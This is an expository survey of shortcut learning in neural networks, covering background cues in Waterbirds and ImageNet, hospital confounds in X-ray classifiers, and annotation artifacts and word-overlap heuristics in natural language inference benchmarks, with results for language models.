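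Training a network to rely less on texture does not necessarily teach it to use overall form. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tested a network that was trained on stylised images and has a high shape bias on the conflict test. As the image tiles were shuffled or rotated, its accuracy fell in much the same way as an ordinary network's.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* describes a more direct test. Doshi and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it names both correctly, and random guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, so the small patterns where pieces meet are not enough to solve the task.

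ResNet-50 scored 17%, and training it on stylised images made little difference. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with captions, scored 78%, close to the human level, although the two transformers had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. A network can therefore classify ordinary photographs accurately without making much use of overall form, but some networks do learn it.

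DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels or captions, scored 61%. To find out how, Doshi and colleagues restricted which parts of the image could exchange information inside the network. Limiting the exchange to nearby parts sharply reduced the score, especially when the limit was applied in the middle layers. Allowing it only between distant parts had little effect, which suggests that DINOv2 recognised these objects by relating parts of the image that were far apart.

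## Backgrounds and other incidental cues in training data

Some researchers study incidental cues by building datasets in which a cue and a label are correlated to a known degree, then measuring how far a network relies on the cue. Others audit existing data, for example by training a network on X-rays from one hospital and testing it on X-rays from another. With a built dataset, researchers can prove that a network relies on a cue, but only one they chose in advance. An audit can reveal that a network relies on a cue nobody planned, but it seldom identifies that cue because two hospitals differ in many ways at once.

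### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced Waterbirds, which is still a standard test of reliance on backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans or lakes) or land (forests). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

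Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the sizes of the four training groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that classified each picture by its background alone would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures, or 95.0%. It would be wrong on all 240 pictures in which the bird and background don't match, so its accuracy would be 0% both on landbirds over water and on waterbirds over land.

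Average accuracy hardly reflects such failures. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training pictures, so a network that misclassified all of them could still average 98.8% on similar data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one group. To measure it reliably, they made a test set in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. They still weighted average accuracy by the training proportions, so it describes data like the training data.

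An ordinary ResNet-50 learned to classify every training picture correctly. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Both figures are higher than the background rule would give, so the network had learned something about the birds, but it seems to have learned the backgrounds first. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the pictures, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, almost the same as the background rule's scores. This fits Fazla and Hashemi's observation that a network responds to these backgrounds much sooner than to the birds.

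### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g for a network with weights θ, and group g has n_g of the n examples, it minimises

Σ (n_g / n) L_g(θ).

Landbirds on land have a weight of 0.73 in this sum and waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.01. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead looks for the weights that give

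min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

An average of losses can't exceed the largest one. A network with a low loss on its worst group therefore has a low loss on any mixture of the groups, including one where half the waterbirds are in forests.

The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η sets how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1, and updates the network in proportion to q_g. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence during training.

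The new objective was not enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training picture. The loss is then close to zero in all four groups, which leaves the objective almost nothing to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues had to keep the network from fitting the data perfectly, either by adding a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in brackets.

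| Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, full training | 60.0% (97.3%) | 76.9% (97.4%) |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% (95.7%) | 84.6% (96.6%) |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% (93.8%) | 86.0% (93.2%) |
| Best settings from a search | 63.7% (97.0%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |

A network that cannot fit all its training pictures gets the rare groups wrong under ordinary training, because errors there add little to the average loss. The same penalty that helps group DRO makes ordinary training worse.

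Sagawa and colleagues achieved most of the improvement with a much simpler method. They showed the network pictures from rare groups more often, so that it trained on equal numbers from each group, and worst-group accuracy reached 88.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network on balanced groups and got about the same result as group DRO.

Group DRO requires someone to name the cue in advance and record it for every training picture, though an approximate record can be enough. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where very few of the blond people are men. With gender recorded, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. When they replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, its worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for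 ordinary training.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried to group pictures without a record of their backgrounds. They used heatmaps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer, and put pictures with similar heatmaps together. Retraining the network's last layer on a balanced sample of these groups brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 92.5%. Their ordinary network already scored 76.8% before retraining, so the result is hard to compare directly with those from other laboratories.

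High worst-group accuracy also holds only for groups like those in the test. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) changed the celebrity data so that the blond men had no glasses in training but wore glasses in the test. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. Their method, which also allows for changes within each group, scored 72.1%. They also point out that three species in Waterbirds have the wrong label. Correcting these labels raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%, so some of the errors measured on the original dataset came from wrong labels.

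### How much rebalancing explains

If the only problem with Waterbirds were the shortage of mismatched pictures, any training set with more of them should work equally well. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, tested a method for choosing a small training set from a large one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many separate features, such as a beak, a branch or a hand. They then chose pictures to make

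Σ log(1 + total strength of feature c in the chosen pictures)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over all features c. The logarithm favours rare features. The first picture with a feature of strength 1 adds log 2, or 0.69, but the hundredth adds only 0.01. They also gave credit to pictures with similar neighbours, to avoid filling the training set with oddities.

The method did not use the four groups, but bird and background did not match in 18.8% of the pictures it chose, compared with 4.0% of a random sample. To separate the effect of this balance from that of the particular pictures, Zhang and colleagues drew other samples with the same group counts. Each training set in the table contains a tenth of Waterbirds, or about 480 pictures. The last column shows the share of test birds the network classified correctly on all four replacement backgrounds.

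| Training pictures | Bird and background disagree | Worst-group accuracy | Right on all four backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Random, matched groups | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Difficult, matched groups | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |
| Easy, matched groups | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Chosen by the method | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |

Matching the groups accounts for 11.4 of the 16.3 points (70%) that the method gained in worst-group accuracy, and for 92% of the gain in the last column, which measures reliance on the background more directly. Most of the remaining gain in worst-group accuracy therefore seems to come from better recognition of the birds. The results for the difficult pictures support this, because those pictures had the right balance of backgrounds, but a network trained on them did no better on its worst group than one trained on a random sample.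 These results apply to small training sets. When trained on all 4,795 pictures, the same network had a worst-group accuracy of 80.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that hands were an incidental cue in NABirds, a collection of ordinary bird photographs. Only 160 of its 23,929 training photographs strongly showed a hand. A random tenth of the collection contained 20 of these, each of a different species, while the subset chosen by their method contained 60, covering 50 species. On test photographs with hands, accuracy was 51.4% after training on the chosen subset and 28.6% after training on the random one. Across all test photographs, the difference was much smaller, 42.9% against 35.6%. When hands appear with many species, they help little in identifying the species, so a network is less likely to rely on them. The accuracy figures for photographs with hands are probably rough, because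 such photographs are rare.

### Swapping the backgrounds of ordinary photographs

The 95% correlation in Waterbirds was the researchers' choice, so the dataset can't show how much networks rely on backgrounds after training on ordinary photographs. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, studied this with photographs from ImageNet, which they sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted each onto the background of another photograph, from either the same class or a random one. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

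A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes correctly classified 89.9% of pictures with a background from the same class and 75.6% of those with a random background, a gap of 14.3 points. The gap ranged from 13 to 22 points across the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on these classes, and from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. In their tests, neither finer categories nor more training pictures fully explained the smaller gap.

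Backgrounds alone carry a lot of information. Networks trained on pictures without the objects were correct about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A small part of this accuracy may come from the size of the region the researchers covered up, since a network trained only on cut-out objects scored 23% on the same pictures.

For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, since they tried many backgrounds and needed only one to succeed. They also report that a network trained on a smaller dataset needed the background to classify 35% of the photographs, meaning that it was right on the original but wrong when the object had a random background. The ResNet-50 above was wrong on only 24% of the pictures with random backgrounds, so it can't have needed the original background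 for more than 24%.

Training on random backgrounds largely removed classifiers' reliance on the background. It raised accuracy by 17.3 percentage points on pictures with random backgrounds but lowered it on unaltered photographs.

### Cameras in new places

In Beery and colleagues' camera-trap study, classifiers had error rates of 19% at familiar locations and 41% at new ones. The link between scenery and species arose without anyone arranging it, because each camera recorded its own mix of animals. As the compression account of learning predicts, a network trained on many pictures from few places can gain from recognising the place. Doing so also improves its score when it is tested on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days.

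The overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and new locations, so a change in how common the animals were probably did not cause the drop in accuracy. Difficult single frames do not explain it either. The cameras take short bursts of pictures, and when Beery and colleagues counted a burst as correct if the network was right on any frame in it, the error rate was still 14.9% at familiar locations and 28.7% at new ones. They also tried training the network so that its internal activity would not reveal the location, but this did not help.

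The results do not show which differences between places mattered, because the lighting and the cameras changed along with the scenery. To measure the effect of scenery alone, researchers would have to paste the same animals into the scenes from other cameras, as in Waterbirds. The camera-trap pictures are still useful for testing the combined effect of changing places. *WildIng* (2026) uses them with photographs from the Serengeti to test models on a region they were not trained on.

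### Hospitals and X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, audited such a model using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

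They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia, using X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals pooled, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The pooled score was higher mainly because the network could also tell the hospitals apart. On X-rays from Indiana its AUC was 0.815, which is lower than the pooled score but at least as good as its score within either training hospital.

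The size of this effect follows from the numbers of patients. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the higher score. It ranks a pair correctly when the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, and it ties when both are from the same hospital, so its AUC is about

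0.91 × 0.80 + ½ (0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set. They also trained a network to identify the hospital from an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. The labels marking the patient's left or right side were one clue, but many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

To test this explanation, they drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When the rate was about ten times as high at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on the pooled test set but did not improve in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the difference in rates led the network to use the hospital as a cue. The experiment does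 not show which marks on the image identified the hospital, and the Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found similar problems in several X-ray classifiers for COVID-19. They examined which parts of the images influenced the classifiers' answers and concluded that the classifiers relied on features unrelated to the disease. They also concluded that the way developers had collected the images was close to ideal for producing shortcuts. The classifiers appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals. The paper also warns that a good result on outside data does not prove that a classifier uses medical signs. If two hospitals mark their sickest patients' X-rays in the same way, a network that relies on the marks will do well at both.

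Other researchers check the data before training a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate the COVID-19 cases from the rest, a diagnostic network could use that property as a shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections assembled by medical professionals. The method can find only the properties its designers thought to test.

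More recent work shows that a classifier's performance can drop even between sets of images from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from one institution, collected over partly overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set its training images came from and 0.67 on the other. The cause could be a shortcut, a change in the patients or the particular division of the data, and the drop alone doesn't show which. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names patient positioning and text on the image as cues that X-ray models still learn, and notes that more data does not necessarily help.

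### A correlation in the data is not always a rule in the network

An audit of the data alone can also raise a false alarm. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, examined existing classifiers for 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. They gradually altered a photograph until the score for one attribute, such as a pointy nose, fell sharply. A second network that had learned to reconstruct faces kept the altered picture realistic. They then checked how far the scores for other attributes changed with it:

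relative change = (change in the other score) / (change in the first score).

A relative change near 1 means the two classifiers respond to the same changes in the picture, and a value near 0 means the other classifier is unaffected. As a check, Cohen and colleagues added part of the score for arched eyebrows to a classifier for smiling. In one example, the relative change between the two rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

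Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in the training labels, but altering a face to change one score changed the other relatively little. Having a pointy nose and smiling were only weakly correlated, yet altering a face to lower the pointy-nose score also changed the smiling score. The links the classifiers learned therefore did not always match the correlations in the labels. The second finding is less certain, because the network that redraws the faces may change the mouth along with the nose.

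### Context as evidence

The background can help identify an object, and people use context too. An indistinct shape in a pasture is more likely to be a cow than the same shape on a beach, so ignoring the background would lead to more mistakes. The biologists who labelled the camera-trap pictures often looked at a clearer frame from the same burst when an animal was hard to identify.

A classifier trained on Waterbirds can reasonably give the background a lot of weight. The training pictures with a land background include 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, or about 62 to 1. On data like these, the best answer for a bird in a forest is "landbird" unless the bird's own appearance favours "waterbird" by more than 62 to 1. A clear view of a puffin would easily do that, but a small or blurred bird might not. Even the best possible classifier for these data could therefore make more mistakes on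 waterbirds in forests than on waterbirds at sea, so low worst-group accuracy does not by itself prove that a network has used the background badly.

Removing the cue also lowers accuracy on data like the training data. With the best settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%, but average accuracy on such data fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. A developer who was sure that 95% of waterbirds would continue to appear over water should prefer the ordinary network.

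The defence works only if the correlation lasts and the context gives the user useful information. In the pneumonia study, a patient at Mount Sinai was far more likely to have pneumonia than one at the NIH. But a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows where the patient is, and needs to know which patients there have pneumonia. Recognising the hospital raised the score on the pooled data without helping the doctor identify those patients.

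People also seem to give context less weight when they can see the object clearly. In Gairola and colleagues' artificial scenes, placing an object among others it did not usually appear with hardly affected people's answers but made a standard network much less accurate. Xiao and colleagues did not test people but make the same argument, noting that most ImageNet photographs show an object that people can recognise.

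One network can use backgrounds better than another to classify pictures and still be less easily misled by them. Among the five networks trained on all of ImageNet that Xiao and colleagues compared, the least accurate correctly classified 15.7% of pictures that showed only a background, and its accuracy was 13.6 points lower when objects appeared on random backgrounds than on matching ones. The most accurate correctly classified 20.6% of the background-only pictures, but its accuracy was only 7.8 points lower on random backgrounds.

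## Word overlap and other surface cues in language inference

Text classifiers learn shortcuts too, and many of the best-studied examples come from natural language inference. In this task, a model classifies whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". But every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that only checked for shared words would label the pair "entailment".

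Such a model ignores who did what to whom, which is part of what the sentence means. Swapping the doctor and the actor changes what has to happen for the sentence to be true. This feature is not causally central in the psychologists' sense, because it does not produce the sentence's other features. It is an implicit default, since people who label sentence pairs take it for granted and no label states it.

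### Guessing the label from one sentence

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the two largest early datasets. For the Stanford dataset, SNLI, they read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI, or MNLI, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

A classifier should not be able to do language inference well without reading the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple classifier only the hypotheses. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly. Always choosing the most common label would give 34% and 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network and reached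 69% and 55%. Their network beat the most common label on six of ten datasets. On one of these six, it labelled 86.6% of examples correctly, more than the best published system that read both sentences.

The cues came from how workers wrote sentences quickly. To contradict a caption, they often used words such as "nobody" and "no", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose. To write one that had to be true, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged this, because an example in the instructions paired a caption about two dogs in a field with "There are animals outdoors".

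Workers also produced true sentences by deleting words from the caption. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Because the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of such hypotheses are entailed.

These results show that the datasets contain cues, but a model that reads both sentences might ignore them. To check, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and those it had got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences was right on 93.4% of the first group and 72.7% of the second in SNLI, and on 87.6% and 64.1% in MNLI. The models probably used the cues, but the first group may also be easier for a model that does compare the sentences, because a hypothesis about an animal often follows from a premise about a dog.

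Deleting pairs with obvious cues would not solve the problem. If developers removed every contradiction that contains "no", for example, the word would remain in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a cue for those labels.

### HANS

A more direct test uses sentence pairs on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) applies this to three rules that a model might learn from MNLI, in a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

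| Rule: a premise entails | Where the rule is right | Where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made from its words (lexical overlap) | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
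| any complete grammatical unit within it (constituent) | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, and all three work well on the MNLI training data. The lexical overlap rule has 2,158 pairs supporting it and 261 contradicting it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. The subsequence rule has 1,274 supporting and 72 contradicting, and the constituent rule has 1,004 and 58.

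A model may not learn much about word order even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else. That leaves 128 exceptions among 392,702 training pairs, or about one in 3,000. Word overlap is predictive and easy to compute, and theory suggests that training favours such cues.

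For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, making 30,000 pairs in total. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in any arrangement, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it described something odd. Where a template depended on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

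They tested four models trained on MNLI. One ignores word order, one reads words in sequence, and one receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The fourth, BERT, is a transformer first trained on a large body of text. All four were almost always right when the rules gave the right answer, but when the rules gave the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

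BERT did best on lexical overlap, but its accuracy varied by sentence type. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on pairs that simply swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

The sentences are hard for people too. Crowd workers labeled 76% of a sample correctly, below the 92% that an earlier study reported for MNLI. Three linguists labeled 97% correctly. But the crowd workers did about the same on entailed pairs (75%) as on the rest (77%), so their mistakes did not follow the overlap rules.

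Because every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, a model that answered "entailment" to any short, artificial sentence would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap. The counts in the training data make overlap the more likely explanation, but HANS has no low-overlap pairs that could rule out the alternative.

### Adding counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. The retrained models did very well on HANS, but the model without word order still failed on pairs where order matters. BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, while the accuracy of the model without word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

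To test whether the models had only memorised the templates, the researchers left some templates out of the added data and tested the models on those. BERT handled some of them well, including sentences that begin with an adverb such as "certainly", which guarantees that the rest of the sentence is true, or "probably", which doesn't.

BERT failed completely on others. In one experiment, the added data included passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis, like the one about the doctor and the actor, but none that did. BERT then scored 0% on the entailed ones, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed". The counterexamples showed that overlap was unreliable, but BERT could label them correctly without working out who had paid whom.

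Some of the benefit extended to sentences unlike those in HANS. BERT improved on a separate set of comparisons, in which a model must judge, for example, whether "the cat is nastier than the dog" implies the reverse. The improvement was large on short sentences and modest on long ones.

A developer can also change the training method so that a model relies less on known cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that searches a dataset for cues, checks them statistically and then trains a model this way. Ordinary BERT was right on 9.5% of the HANS pairs where lexical overlap is misleading. The system raised this to 54% and lowered MNLI accuracy by about one point. The result varied greatly between training runs, and 54% is still close to guessing. The score was 40% when the system searched only for single words that predict a label, so that search misses some of the cues that matter.

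### Removing the nouns

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested whether large language models also rely on surface cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the sentences and measured how much accuracy remained. The pair about the doctor and the actor becomes "The was paid by the" and "The paid the", which no longer show who paid whom. In earlier work by Talman and others, people found many altered pairs difficult or impossible to label.

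The study covers eight language models and several smaller networks trained directly on the task, including RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Because the models start from different accuracies, it compares them by the share of above-chance performance each one keeps, which is the relative accuracy that Burgert and colleagues calculated for altered images. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8% without nouns. With three labels, guessing gives 33.3%, so RoBERTa kept (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%, of its above-chance performance.

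Deleting words can also push a model towards one answer. When the nouns were deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs. Where the researchers had a model's scores for each possible answer, they corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score across all pairs before choosing the highest. The correction raised the share that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept from 22% to 49%.

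The ANLI dataset has fewer surface cues in its hypotheses than MNLI because its annotators wrote them to fool strong models. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced ANLI, reports that models given only the hypothesis did poorly on it.

| System | MNLI accuracy | Kept without nouns | ANLI accuracy | Kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 88% | 72% | 56% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89% | 70% | 62% | 19% |
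| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 63% | 75% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 56% | 71% | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 81% | 36% | 64% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning first | 72% | 43% | 78% | 38% |

The systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. This gap shows that the result depends heavily on what the datasets contain. Model size made little difference, since OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

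### Cues or memory

Language models may have seen MNLI during training, so they might recognise a pair even without its nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for the benchmark sentences in a public text collection that OLMo's developers had used for an earlier version of the model. The collection contained 72% of the premises from the first part of ANLI but only 21% of those from MNLI. If having seen the premises helped a model cope with missing nouns, ANLI should have been easier than MNLI.

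They also compared pairs whose premises they had found with pairs whose premises they hadn't. Only seven of the 80 comparisons showed a difference that was unlikely to be chance, and those seven differences were not all in the same direction. The search detects only exact copies, so it could have missed reworded ones.

For a stronger test, the researchers used new sentences. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions and examples, while others followed instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept 168 pairs in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid the cues and 52 taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

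| | MNLI-style pairs | Pairs without known cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on full sentences | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the other pairs when the nouns were removed, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Memorization cannot explain this, because none of the models had seen either kind of pair. The advantage reversed in all seven models tested when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words such as "not" and "never". The models must therefore have been using some of the removed words.

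The new pairs probably contain stronger cues than MNLI because language models wrote them. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only version of BERT, trained on SNLI, correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's test pairs but 88% of pairs written by GPT-4. In the newer study, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI correctly labelled 54% of MNLI pairs and 66% of the new MNLI-style pairs.

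The known cues do not explain everything, since models still kept 37% to 57% on the pairs without them, well above the figures for ANLI. Some of what remains may come from unidentified cues, or from verbs that alone determine the answer. Small differences between the two sets of new pairs mean little, because the sets also differ in length and a single volunteer labelled most of the pairs.

Prior knowledge, like a surface cue, can let a model answer correctly without using the evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark on which a simple classifier could not predict the answers from the wording of the questions. Without the evidence passages, five models still kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they had already learned the answers.

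### Replacing nouns with symbols

Replacing each noun with a symbol, and using the same symbol every time that noun appears, preserves the relations between the things in a sentence. For example, "X1 was paid by X2" still does not imply "X1 paid X2". A model that relies on sentence structure should therefore lose little accuracy on tasks that don't require knowing what the nouns mean.

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) made this change to three tests of causal reasoning. On CRASS, which asks what would have happened in altered situations, the average accuracy of nine large models fell by 29.6 percentage points, from 91.6% to 62.0%. On e-CARE, which asks for likely causes and effects, it fell by 18.0 points, from about 81% to 63%. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

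Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning once familiar words are removed. Results on CRASS and e-CARE are weak evidence for this conclusion because both benchmarks test common sense. A person asked what happens when X1 falls on X2 needs to know whether X1 is a wine glass or a pillow. Yu and Zhou did not test people, so it is unknown how much a careful reader's performance would also drop.

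The third test, CLadder, is fairer because its questions state the probabilities needed to answer them. On questions about the effects of an intervention, the nine large models lost only 6.7 points on average. Five smaller models lost 7.6 points on ordinary questions and almost nothing on questions that already used made-up words. Familiar words may have been helping them, but several of these models were already near chance on the questions with made-up words, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

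The replacement also damaged some questions. One gives the chance of an alarm ringing for people who do and do not "drink coffee", then asks about the effect of "drinking coffee". The altered version replaced "drinking" with a symbol but left "drink" unchanged, so the wording of the question no longer matched that of the probabilities. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some altered phrases are ungrammatical but doubt that this explains the main result.

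### Reasoning before answering

Early attempts to have language models analyse a sentence before answering often made the overlap problem worse. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on 600 pairs from HANS after showing them eight solved examples from MNLI. GPT-4 was right on 97% of pairs where the overlap rules work and 64% of pairs where they fail. When the examples also described the structure of each sentence, and GPT-4 had to write such a description before answering, its accuracy on the pairs where the rules fail fell to 58%.

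Eight of the ten models did worse on the misleading pairs under this procedure. GPT-3 fell from 82% to 2% on those pairs and rose from 56% to 99% on the others, so it was answering "entailment" to nearly everything. These models were imitating a style of analysis from a few examples. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length before answering.

Grok 4.7, the only such model in the noun-removal study, was also the only one that did not show the large gap between MNLI and ANLI, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. The evidence is thin. The researchers tested it on only 400 items per task, which leaves a margin of error of more than ten points on the MNLI figure, and they could not correct for a preference for one answer. On the new sentences, Grok 4.7's results were similar to those of the other models. It kept 50% on the MNLI-style pairs and 42% on those without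 the known cues.

In the symbol experiment, Yu and Zhou tested DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before answering. It lost 15.7 points on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, less than the average for the nine models that answered immediately. About a fifth of its responses contained no usable answer, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested more directly whether models can identify who did what to whom. They used sentences with up to six nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Half of the 360 sentences described plausible events. The other half swapped the actions, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". A model that relies on what usually happens should do worse on the swapped sentences.

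The table gives the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on sentences with six nested clauses, with its extended reasoning switched off and on.

| Questions | Plausible, off | Implausible, off | Plausible, on | Implausible, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did what to whom | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |
| Counting things and indirect descriptions | 56% | 57% | 84% | 71% |
| Causes and consequences | 18% | 16% | 59% | 61% |

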